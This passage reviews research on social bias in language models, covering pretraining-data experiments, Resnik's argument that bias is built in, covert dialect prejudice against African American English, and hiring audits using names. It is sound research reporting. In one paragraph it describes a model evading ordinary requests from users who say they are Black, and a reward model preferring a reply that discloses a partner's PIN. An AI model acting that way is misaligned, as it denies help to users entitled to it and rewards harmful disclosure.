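Guilbeault and colleagues found matching patterns at each stage from the web to the résumé, but they did not change the training text and retrain a model to see whether its output would change, which is the test needed to establish a cause. The age gap in the résumés could have come partly from post-training, for example.

Researchers have studied how pretraining text affects bias in open models. In a much-cited 2023 paper, Shangbin Feng and colleagues traced political bias from pretraining text to models and then to the tasks those models performed. The same year, Stella Biderman and colleagues swapped masculine and feminine pronouns late in a model's pretraining to see how this affected its gender bias.

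In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) refined the pronoun method using OLMo 2, a model whose developers have published its training text and copies saved during training. Each test sentence contains two professions and a pronoun, as in "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design," and the model has to say whom the pronoun refers to. A model is biased on this test if it does better when the pronoun fits the stereotype. The team picked professions for which the model was biased, found the documents that mentioned them in one stretch of the training text, and reversed the stereotyped pronouns. They then resumed training from the copy saved just before that stretch, using the altered text.

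Bias fell in both sizes of model that Nadkarni and colleagues tried, for both stereotypically male and stereotypically female jobs. They kept everything else in the training the same and repeated each run to allow for chance, so this is strong evidence that the pronouns were a cause, though, as they stress, not necessarily the only one. They also changed only a short stretch early in training, so the effect might fade by the end.

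Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, trained small models from scratch on about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. In one experiment, they added a gender-reversed copy of every sentence containing a gendered word. Bias fell clearly, but it fell only a little when they added the same number of random duplicates instead, so balance mattered more than repetition. In another experiment, they deleted every sentence that a classifier had marked as toxic or hateful, about 3.4% of the total. This reduced bias more than deleting the same number of harmless sentences did. Having a larger language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely helped surprisingly little, possibly because the rewriting model introduced its own biases.

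These models are tiny and fill in blanks instead of writing résumés. The newest experiment, from November 2026, suggests that their results will not fully apply to other models. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models, each with a billion weights, that differed only in their training text. On one stereotype test, models trained on two different collections scored 61.0% and 61.9%, where 50% would mean no preference. A model trained on a mixture of the two scored 63.5%, worse than either. Keeping only the "highest-quality" tenth of the documents raised the score on a second test for one collection and lowered it for another.

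Chance also affects bias. Ten models were trained on the same text from different random starting points, and their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by more than 19 percentage points. Training text does cause bias, but nobody yet has a method for removing it that works across text collections and kinds of bias.

### Resnik's argument that bias is built in

The linguist Philip Resnik thinks such repairs miss the real problem. In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024), a position paper that *Computational Linguistics* accepted in March 2025, he argues that harmful bias follows from the models' design. Like Weidinger and colleagues, he starts from the fact that developers train a model to match human text. To do that well, he argues, the model has to capture much of what lies behind the text, including people's prejudices as well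 as their grammar and knowledge of the world.

Resnik again uses the example of nurses. In America today, a nurse is a healthcare worker, is likely to wear blue at work, and is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first fact is part of what the word means, while the other two just happen to be true. Using the second to guess who is a nurse is harmless, but it would be wrong to use the third to assume at a party that the woman in the dress is a nurse and the man in the suit is not. The model learns all three as patterns of words that occur together, and according to Resnik, nothing in pretraining marks the third as one it should not act on.

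Resnik does not think post-training can reliably supply the missing distinction. The raters are few, their instructions reflect the developer's views, and norms change. Developers also penalise the model for moving too far from its pretrained version, because otherwise it may start producing gibberish that happens to earn high ratings, so they have to stop before they have removed everything they dislike. He compares the process to squeezing a balloon, which then bulges somewhere else. He would prefer systems that represent a word's stable meaning separately from the associations it has picked up.

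Resnik answers the objection that people are biased too by arguing that people have long experience of recognising and countering human prejudice, but very little with a model's. A model is also a design that its makers can change. He concedes that he has no proof that models fail to learn the distinction, and that his conclusion depends on current practice, especially training on vast, largely unselected text. The experiments with altered text are relevant to that assumption because they show that selection can weaken an association, though not that it can remove every harmful one.

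### When the association stays and the output changes

Resnik's case is strongest on what happens inside the model. Yahia and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the word for a group, such as "Italy", which disrupted the model's preference for the stereotyped sentence. They then restored the undisturbed internal values at one point in the network and measured how much of the preference came back. In three families of small models, values from before post-training restored the preference in the post-trained model about as well as that model's own values did, so post-training had left the association largely where it was. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) also supports Resnik's case. When users mentioned a demographic trait, the models' internal estimate of their expertise changed, and tests of the answers alone understated the difference.

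But an association inside a model does not settle what the model will do with a job applicant. Resnik's own definition of harmful bias makes this clear. It compares a model's outputs in two conditions:

D( P(output | full input) ‖ P(output | input without the forbidden information) )

D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and is zero if they are identical. (The paper takes the inverse of D, which looks like a slip, since a model that did not use the forbidden information would then have infinite bias.) By this measure, a model that gives Daniel and Danielle the same chances has no harmful bias in that decision, whatever associations it has stored. Resnik would answer that the bias may surface in another task, and the dialect experiments he cites give this some support. This is a reason to test many tasks, but it does not show that every decision will be biased.

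Language models can reverse human hiring bias rather than copy it. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) had 29 models choose between candidates for 177 occupations, with each candidate's race, sex and disability explicitly stated. The post-trained models chose Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical white candidates, whereas human employers in past experiments gave equally qualified Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than white ones. The models also chose women 13% more often than men, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

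The pretrained versions favoured and penalised the same groups, but only slightly. Across ten matched pairs, post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disability. Qualifications also had almost no effect on the pretrained versions' choices, so part of the increase may have come from post-training making nearly random choices less random, which gave every factor more weight. As a possible cause of the increased disability penalty, Wang and colleagues point to the post-training data of one open model, whose safety examples contain about a third fewer texts supporting equality for disabled people than for women. This is a correlation, and they did not retrain the model to test whether it is causal.

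These results support one half of Resnik's position. He predicted that human feedback would replace one set of poorly understood biases with another, and preferring women over otherwise identical men is still disparate treatment. But the results count against the idea that prejudice in the web text determines who loses. In this test, the developers' later training affected the size of the effect more than pretraining did, and the candidates who lost were disabled people, men and white people.

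Resnik considers the objection that nobody had shown these biases harming anyone, and he found it surprisingly difficult to locate systematic studies of actual harm. The experiments had models make hypothetical decisions about invented people. He answers that a drug company would have to act on laboratory evidence of this kind, and that AI companies should be at least as cautious. This is a fair argument for caution, but it leaves the size of the harm unknown. No employer received the 34,560 résumés that ChatGPT wrote, so nobody lost a job over their scores.

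## The same sentence in two dialects

Models that favour a candidate identified as Black in her file, as the models in Wang and colleagues' study did, may still rate her lower for the way she writes. People rarely state their race in a message, but their dialect can suggest it. Several experiments since 2024 have therefore given models the same content in African American English (AAE, also called AAVE) and Standard American English (SAE), without mentioning race.

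The experiments separate two kinds of bias. Overt bias appears when the text names a group, as when a model completes a sentence about Black people with an insult. Covert bias appears when the only sign of the group is indirect, such as grammar. A model could describe Black people very positively and still rate the writer of an AAE message as lazier than the writer of the same message in SAE.

### How the test works

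Sociolinguists have long used "matched guise" experiments, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and rate the speakers' character. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to language models in a preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. *Nature* published the work that August as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*.

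One of their AAE texts begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and ends "cus they be feelin too real". The SAE version begins "I am so happy" and ends "because they feel too real". The "be" in the AAE text is a regular part of AAE grammar and marks something habitual. The researchers placed each text in an unfinished sentence, such as "A person who says '…' tends to be", and recorded the probability the model assigned to each adjective on a list, including "intelligent" and "lazy", as the next word.

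For an adjective x and n pairs of texts, the score is:

q(x) = (1/n) × Σ log [ P(x | AAE text) / P(x | SAE text) ]

To score an adjective, they divided its probability after the AAE text by its probability after the SAE text, took the logarithm, and averaged over all the pairs. If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the AAE version and 1% after the SAE version, the ratio is 2 and its natural logarithm is about 0.69. If the two probabilities were swapped, the logarithm would be about −0.69. A score of zero means the dialect made no difference on average.

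The score is a ratio, so a word doesn't score higher just because the model is likely to produce it after any text. But the ratio doesn't show how likely the word is. A rise from 0.001% to 0.002% scores 0.69, the same as any other doubling, although the model would almost never write the word in either case. The score is therefore good evidence of an association inside the model, but weaker evidence of what a user would see.

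The test's strongest evidence comes from 2,019 AAE tweets with human translations into SAE. Hofmann and colleagues also ran the test on unmatched tweets in the two dialects, since people who write differently often write about different things too. The results were much the same, but only the matched pairs isolate the effect of dialect.

### Adjectives, jobs and verdicts

The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They compared the adjectives with the Princeton Trilogy, a series of surveys from 1933, 1951 and 1969, and with a follow-up from 2012. In these surveys, Americans picked the words they thought best described an ethnic group. GPT-4's five strongest associations with AAE were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". OpenAI did not release enough of GPT-4's probabilities for a full comparison with the surveys, but the other four models'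 associations matched the answers from 1933 best and those from 2012 least.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' covert stereotypes are more negative than any recorded in people. The comparison is uneven, because the people surveyed knew they were giving an opinion about Black Americans, whereas the test of the models hid its subject. People are also harsher when the subject is hidden. In an experiment that the paper cites, listeners judged a Black speaker giving an alibi to be more criminal and less trustworthy when the speaker used AAE. To show that models are worse than people, researchers would need to give both the same hidden test.

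The team then replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The models linked AAE least to jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most to jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. Jobs more strongly linked to AAE tended to have less prestige in a US survey, though the strength of the link accounted for only about 19% of the variation in prestige. For GPT-3.5, which strongly associated AAE with music and entertainment, the pattern was too weak to distinguish from chance.

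Finally, they had the models decide hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said, in one dialect or the other:

| Decision | AAE | SAE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction for an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% | 6.6 pp |
| Death sentence for first-degree murder | 27.7% | 22.8% | 4.9 pp |

The statements were the same tweets as before, such as a remark about bad dreams, and had nothing to do with any crime. A conviction rate of 62% on that basis therefore means little by itself, and only the differences between the dialects are informative. The gap in convictions appeared in all four models that could be given that test, and the gap in death sentences appeared in every model except T5, an older Google model.

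Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the stereotypes came from a general bias against unfamiliar or untidy writing. They tried other dialects, including Appalachian English, and text with artificial errors, and neither explained the stereotypes. They also tested eight features of AAE one at a time, such as using "finna" for something about to happen and dropping "is" and "are". Each one evoked the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly.

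### What human feedback changed

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor, GPT-3.5, because OpenAI trained only the latter with human feedback. When the prompt named Black people, GPT-3's top adjectives were "aggressive", "loud", "radical", "musical" and "lazy". GPT-3.5's were "brilliant", "passionate", "musical", "imaginative" and "artistic". On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the average rating of the adjectives rose from −0.22 to 1.05. When the prompt used dialect without naming Black people, the average moved from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could be due to chance.

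Human feedback thus widened the gap between overt and covert bias by reducing overt bias. In its discussion, the *Nature* paper also describes models trained with human feedback as having stronger covert prejudice. Its comparison does not establish that, because the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 was not statistically significant. The evidence about model size is clearer. Larger models predicted AAE text better and showed less overt prejudice, but more covert prejudice.

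A developer who tested only with the word "Black" would have concluded that the training had worked. Resnik cites this result to support his argument about post-training.

### Nineteen newer models

GPT-4 is now an old model, and its successors have had far more post-training. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models from nine organisations between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He wrote 15 short self-introductions in SAE and an AAE version of each, then had the models answer yes or no to questions about the person. The gap is the share of yes answers for AAE minus the share for SAE, averaged over the models:

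| Question | Gap | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77.4 pp | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −68.8 pp | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −30.5 pp | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −17.9 pp | 16 of 19 |
| Self-disciplined | −14.8 pp | 16 of 19 |
| Attended university | −6.1 pp | 14 of 19 |

On a separate set of 20 messages expressing frustration or confrontation, the models also called the AAE versions angry 15.3 percentage points more often and toxic 9.1 points more often.

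The largest gaps are not the strongest evidence of prejudice. Törnberg points out that there is no linguistic reason to score AAE lower for professionalism, but whether writing is "professional" depends partly on social convention. When a model answers no, the answer may accurately reflect that many American offices expect SAE. That convention may be unfair, but describing it is different from expressing a low opinion of the writer.

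Intelligence is another matter, because no convention makes a person less intelligent for saying "they be feelin" instead of "they feel". Hireability falls between the two, since employers' conventions affect it, but it is close to what a screening program has to decide. These two gaps, of 17.9 and 30.5 pp, therefore weigh more than the gap of 77.4 pp. The contrast between the second and last rows of the table supports this reading. The models were far less willing to call the AAE writer an educated speaker, but only slightly less willing to answer that the person had been to university. (The introductions did not mention education, so the models may seldom have answered yes for either dialect.)

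The design probably makes dialect count for more than it would in a real application. The introductions resembled those in Törnberg's other experiment, where a typical one read, "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." They named no job or qualifications, so the models had little to judge except the wording. The experiment also used only 15 introductions. Asking about them thousands of times measures each model's reaction to those texts very precisely, but it does not show how the model would react to others.

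Results also varied widely between models. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rated 80.8% of the SAE writers as hireable, but only 54.3% of the AAE writers. It associated 22.0% of the AAE writers with prison and 26.9% with drug use, compared with 0% and 0.4% of the SAE writers. An employer's choice of model could therefore matter a great deal, even though none of the 19 models rated the AAE writers as more hireable.

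In the same project, all 19 models slightly favoured Black names over white ones on hireability. Törnberg suggests that developers have overcorrected the bias that auditors look for, while leaving the one that few test for. That would fit the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but he did not compare models before and after post-training.

### Rating two people at once

Törnberg showed the models ten texts at a time, with the two dialects mixed together, which may have enlarged the gaps. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann and had three models score each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as politeness and laziness. They showed the model one tweet at a time in one condition and both versions together in the other.

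The study compared the conditions using Cohen's d, the average difference between the two scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 rated tweets singly, d exceeded 0.5 for 8 of the 12 traits. When it rated them in pairs, d exceeded 0.5 for 11, and the average d rose by about 52%. The other two models, a small Llama and a small OpenAI model, also showed larger gaps for most traits when rating in pairs, but other versions of Llama did not do so consistently.

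Employers rank applicants against each other, so a test that presents one person at a time could understate the effect of dialect on a shortlist. But a recruiter would never see two applicants express the same thought in two dialects. When a model compares a matched pair, the two texts differ only in dialect, whereas real applicants also differ in experience and skill.

Kondapally and colleagues also tried telling the model which dialect each tweet was in. In side-by-side ratings, the label widened the gap for DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI model. This experiment measured something different from Hofmann's, although Kondapally and colleagues present the result as contradicting Hofmann's finding that overt bias is milder. Hofmann's overt test named a race and included no dialect text, while this one added a label to a tweet that was still in dialect. Together, the results suggest that post-training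 has taught models to be careful with the word "Black" but not with the name of a dialect.

The team then trained the small Llama to give each AAE tweet the same scores it had given the SAE version. The gap shrank for about half the traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but the results for side-by-side ratings were inconsistent.

### When stating one's race has the worse effect

Covert bias is not always worse than overt bias. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) studied whether a model will help at all by asking two open models to complete sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some requests the user stated his race, and in others he gave the instruction in a dialect.

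One model, Alibaba's Qwen, never declined. The other, Google's Gemma, failed to complete the sentence 1,743 times, but only 38 of these were outright refusals and the rest were evasions, such as asking for a prompt that the user had already supplied. Gemma evaded 630 requests when the user said he was Black and 116 when the instruction was in AAE, out of roughly 2,200 of each kind. In the researchers' statistical analysis, a refusal was more likely when users said they were Black than when they said they were white, while using AAE made a refusal less likely.

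Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect gets around the model's safety training, but their figures suggest a simpler explanation, that stating a race caused the extra evasions and writing in dialect merely avoided stating it. When the user wrote in SAE and stated no race, Gemma evaded 95 requests, about as few as in AAE. The experiment also used only one AAE instruction, which the researchers wrote with help from a language model, so another wording might have given a different result.

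The result still limits what one can conclude from Hofmann's work. Post-training that makes a model write flattering adjectives about Black people can also make it less helpful to a user who mentions being Black. Whether dialect or an explicit statement of race does more harm depends on whether the model is judging the person or answering them.

### Filters, parody and reward models

Hofmann and colleagues think that the covert stereotypes come from pretraining text, which includes "mock ebonics", or parodies of Black speech. They argue that developers' filters and human raters remove much of the open racism because people recognise it, but leave in prejudice about dialect because few people notice it. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

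In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a program to search for AAE in 12 public text collections. In those meant for general training, it flagged between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents. Even these figures are probably too high, because native speakers who checked a sample from C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, found features of AAE in fewer than half of the flagged documents. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names.

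C4 is especially relevant because Google trained T5, one of the models Hofmann tested, on it. Its makers' blocklist cut the number of documents flagged as AAE by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604, but cut the whole collection by only about 8%. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters that score text for language, toxicity or quality, and 13 were more likely to discard AAE pages than mainstream ones. These pages were not translations of each other, so subject matter and swearing may explain some of the difference. Song lyrics, for instance, made up a noticeable part of the AAE in C4.

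The native speakers thought 51% of the texts with AAE features in filtered C4 were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertising, and some from forum users exaggerating it. The annotators judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but they agreed with each other on this no more often than chance, so that figure is unreliable.

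A model that has read little AAE may misunderstand it, but that doesn't explain why it would link the dialect to "lazy" or to prison. If misunderstanding were the cause, the larger models in Hofmann's study, which handled AAE better, should have been less prejudiced, but they were more prejudiced. The more likely source is therefore what people write in and around imitation AAE. This is consistent with *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026), which asked three models to write in the dialect and compared the results with interviews and tweets by native speakers. The models usually underused or misused its grammar, and they repeated stereotypes about African Americans.

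All of this evidence is circumstantial. None of these researchers removed the parodies from the training text and retrained a model, so there is no equivalent of the gender experiments that swapped pronouns. They also could not inspect the training data of commercial models such as GPT-4.

Reward models cannot have created the stereotypes, because GPT-3 had them without any human feedback. They could still make matters worse for AAE speakers. Mire and colleagues found that reward models were less accurate in AAE, and that all 17 in their study scored a mainstream reply higher than an AAE reply even when the user had written in AAE. A language model trained on such scores would learn to answer everyone in SAE.

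That may not be a harm. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used SAE. Mistakes about content are more clearly harmful. When a user asked in SAE for a partner's phone PIN, one reward model scored a refusal higher, but when the user asked in AAE, it scored a reply that gave the PIN higher. This is a single example, and the AAE came from a translation program.

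### From tweets to decisions about people

Much of the evidence depends on dialect that researchers constructed. Törnberg produced his AAE by applying nine grammatical features wherever they would fit, but real speakers do not use every feature at every opportunity. Since Hofmann found stronger stereotypes in texts with more features, constructed texts may exaggerate the effect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) takes the opposite view, citing earlier work in which synthetic AAE understated the effects of the real dialect. Mire's results complicate that claim, since the AAE that the reward models consistently scored lower was machine-translated.

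Experiments that start from real tweets are safer, and they also find an effect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested six open models on 17,479 tweets. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Depending on the model, the sentiment label (positive, negative or neutral) changed for 15% to 53% of tweets when they were rewritten in SAE. But Google's Gemini wrote the SAE versions, so the models may partly have favoured another model's phrasing.

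But people don't write job applications the way they write tweets. Many who use AAE with friends switch to SAE for an employer, which leaves a screening program no dialect to penalise. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the bias could enter through software that scans applicants' social media posts. It could also enter through transcripts of spoken interviews. None of these researchers observed an employer or a court using a language model in this way, so the experiments cannot show how many people, if any, have lost a job or been convicted because of it. The bias may also burden people who never receive a low score. Mire and colleagues cite interviews in which AAE speakers described the effort and frustration of changing how they talk so that language technology will work for them.

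If an employer did use such a program, the law might offer limited help. AAE is not the same as race, because many Black Americans do not speak it and some other people do. A penalty for it therefore looks like disparate impact, which the EEOC no longer pursues by itself. The employer might also never learn of the penalty, because a paired audit that changes only the name on a résumé would not reveal it.

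## Fourteen models judge the same résumés under different names

Many audits test for bias based on names, but few consider dialect. Earlier experiments on human employers give a baseline, because a model that reproduces society's discrimination should favour the same applicants as employers do.

### What employers did

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago. They randomly gave half the résumés white-sounding names, such as Emily Walsh, and the other half Black-sounding names, such as Jamal Jones. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. That is 50% more callbacks for white-sounding names, about the same increase as eight extra years of experience would bring.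 A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names, a rise that could be due to chance.

Nearly twenty years later, Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies (*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, 2022). Within 30 days, the companies had contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap of 2.1 percentage points is 9% of the rate for Black names, compared with 50% in the earlier experiment. This difference is not good evidence that discrimination had faded that much, because the companies in the later study were much larger and contacted applicants nearly three times as often.

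Discrimination also varied widely between companies. Kline and colleagues estimate that the most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. They identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black names and expect at least 22 of those identifications to be right. There was no average gap between men and women, because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

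As a baseline, human employers clearly prefer white names and have no overall preference for either sex. Both experiments measured callbacks rather than job offers and used distinctive names that many Black Americans do not have.

### The same test on language models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a version of this experiment on 14 models from eight developers. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, chosen to match the mix of companies in Kline's study, and wrote four pairs of applicant profiles for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in name. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager, showed it one profile at a time, and asked for a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether to call the applicant for a phone interview.

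The oldest model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from May 2023. In 953 pairs it said yes only to the applicant with the white name, and in 443 only to the one with the Black name. In the other 22,628 pairs both applicants got the same answer, so they cancel out:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 ≈ 0.0212, or 2.12 pp

If the 1,396 split pairs had divided evenly, each side would have had 698. Chance alone would seldom shift that count by more than 40, but the actual count differed by 255.

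The result is almost identical to the 2.1 pp gap that Kline and colleagues measured in employers. (Gao and colleagues put the human gap at 1.6 pp and conclude that the model's was larger, but Kline and colleagues' published article gives 2.1.) Similar gaps can reflect different levels of discrimination when callback rates differ, and employers contacted about 24% of applicants while GPT-3.5-turbo said yes to 91%. White applicants therefore got about 2% more callbacks than Black applicants from the model, compared with 9% more from employers. The model looks much worse when measured by rejections, because it turned down Black applicants about a quarter more often than white ones.

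The task also provided less information than real screening. The prompt gave the company, job title, place and date of the advertisement, but not what the job required, so the models had little basis for telling suitable applicants from unsuitable ones. This may be why the share of yes answers varied so much between models. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b answered yes for 13% of profiles in the test of race and 45% in the test of sex, although the prompt was the same. Gao and colleagues do not explain the difference.

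### The preference changes direction

Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 percentage points (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 3.01 points (Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta), and four showed no clear gap in either direction. Testing 14 models makes it more likely that at least one gap will appear by chance. After a correction for this, seven of the nine gaps remain clear.

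The results for sex changed direction too. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 pp, while ten of the 12 later models with results favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 pp. The largest gap was in Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which answered yes for about 28% of women and 22% of men with the same profile. Large US employers had no average preference for either sex, so both the earlier preference for men and the later one for women differ from the human baseline.

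Four of the models came from OpenAI:

| Model | Release | Yes to white name only | Yes to Black name only | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | 2.12 pp for white names | 1.92 pp for men |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 381 | 527 | 0.61 pp for Black names | 1.85 pp for women |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | none clear | 0.68 pp for women |
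| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | none clear | none clear |

Gao and colleagues suggest that models first copied the bias in their training text, then overcorrected it, and then moved towards neutrality as developers' methods improved. OpenAI's models fit that account on average. But GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to the two names in 1,775 pairs (7.4%), compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. It resembles the invented Program B, whose answers often changed with the name but in both directions. Some of these differences may not be caused by the names, because models can answer the same prompt differently even at a temperature of zero. Gao and colleagues did not repeat their requests to measure how often this happened.

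Other developers' models do not follow the same pattern. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, is the newest model in the test and favoured Black names by 1.60 percentage points, the second-largest racial gap of the fourteen. Among Anthropic's small models, Claude 3 Haiku showed no clear racial gap, while Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured Black names by 0.70 points. The preference for women shrank from 5.80 points in the older model to 0.41 in the newer one.

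Another weakness is that only one of the 14 models, GPT-3.5-turbo, dates from 2023, so the change between generations depends on how typical that model was. It may not have been typical in how it treated men and women. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested seven older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. Taken together, the models were 14.46% more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé. Llama 2 came out in 2023, so the preference for women did not begin with the models of 2024.

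### More hireable, less self-disciplined

Törnberg also tested names, alongside the dialect experiment. He inserted 200 first names into 211 short self-introductions and had 19 models answer 39 yes-or-no questions about the person. The gap is the share of yes answers for a minority group's names minus the share for white names in the same texts:

| Names | "Hireable" | Models with a gap in that direction | "Self-disciplined" | Models with a gap in that direction |
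|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab | +7.6 pp | 19 of 19 | −2.6 pp | 18 of 19 |
| Black | +3.1 pp | 19 of 19 | −6.0 pp | 18 of 19 |
| Asian | +3.0 pp | 17 of 19 | −3.1 pp | 19 of 19 |
| Hispanic | −0.1 pp | no pattern | −2.8 pp | 17 of 19 |

The models were more likely to hire people with Arab, Black or Asian names and less likely to call them self-disciplined. Other answers followed familiar stereotypes. Seventeen models rated people with Asian names as more intelligent, by 4.3 percentage points on average, and 18 rated them as less confident, by 3.6 points.

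Most of these gaps are small, and few are statistically significant individually. Across all models, questions and groups, 116 of 2,964 tests (about 4%) passed Törnberg's significance threshold. On hireability, 12 models had a significant gap for Arab names and none did for Black names. On self-discipline, seven models had a significant gap for Black names.

Much of the case therefore depends on how often the models agree, and all 19 did. The models are not independent, because they learned from overlapping text and judged the same introductions and names. Their agreement is therefore less striking than 19 fair coins all landing the same way, which would happen about once in 262,000 attempts. It is good evidence of a shared tendency in response to this material, but weaker evidence about names in general.

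The choice of names adds some noise. Törnberg selected them partly with a program that measured how closely each name was associated with phrases such as "Arab person", and his Arab list includes Arlene, Alain and Rajesh. Mislabelled names like these would tend to make the measured gap smaller than the true one. His list for Black women includes old-fashioned names such as Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which suggest age as much as race and could create a gap that has more to do with age.

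Even so, the difference between the two questions matters to anyone buying a screening program. An employer who asks a model whether to interview an applicant may get a slight preference for Black names. If the employer instead asks it to rate self-discipline, ambition and confidence and adds up the ratings, the same model could rank applicants with those names lower. An audit of only the first question would not detect this.

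### Pay, caste and the wording of advertisements

Newer audits differ on which groups benefit, partly because they test different decisions. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, November 2026) reports an audit in which five models estimated salaries from 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions for two sexes and six ethnic groups. The models acted either as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior specialist. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male version, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year.

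Names alone did not produce that gap, because the male and female versions also had different pronouns, titles and descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four of the models, Keita and colleagues paired the male name, title and pronouns with the female description, and the female ones with the male description. The male description raised the pay estimate in every case. With the description held constant, a man's name, title and pronouns raised it by 1.2% to 1.5% in three of the four models acting as the ordinary recruiter, but in only one acting as the senior specialist. Some male descriptions, such as "business leader", could legitimately justify higher pay, so the effect of the name, title and pronouns is better evidence of discrimination.

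Both this audit and Gao's tested GPT-4o-mini. The model chose women for callbacks more often than men, but it estimated higher pay for the male version of a résumé. When the descriptions were the same, it showed no clear pay gap. The two audits' results are therefore compatible, at least for this model.

Gerszberg and colleagues also found that older models were generally more willing to hire women, but five of the seven they tested recommended lower pay for women on average. Across all industries, the pay gap was less than three cents on the dollar. Telling the models to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion did not reliably reduce the bias, and neither did telling them to give reasons for their answers. The same model could therefore help a woman get an interview but lower the salary an employer offers her.

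Race produced no such regular pattern in Keita's audit. When the models acted as ordinary recruiters, 19 of 30 comparisons between ethnic groups were significant for GPT-3.5 and none were for Llama. Asian versions of the résumés tended to receive the highest estimates, and white and Native American versions the lowest. But when Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the applicant's group, the models recognised the white versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. The models may therefore have given white applicants low estimates because their résumés showed no obvious minority background.

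Other researchers have reported that fairly recent models disadvantage Black applicants. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Jiafu An and colleagues, with about 361,000 résumés, in which a GPT model scored women higher and Black men lower. Gao and colleagues report a racial gap averaged over men and women, which could hide such a pattern. They gave the models profiles of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, so they had the data to check, but they did not publish results for the four groups separately.

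Little evidence comes from outside the United States. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on résumés with Indian surnames for 14 kinds of job in India. Some surnames were associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that India's constitution protects because of historical discrimination. They found no significant difference in scores or shortlisting between these surnames and others.

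Individual scores could still differ a lot. GPT-oss-120b scored the same weakened résumé for an IT job 55 out of 100 under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". Roy and colleagues picked out such pairs after seeing the scores, and some pairs differed in the opposite direction, so the pairs do not show caste bias. The researchers also cite an earlier study in which models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, and another that found no significant effect of caste in interview transcripts.

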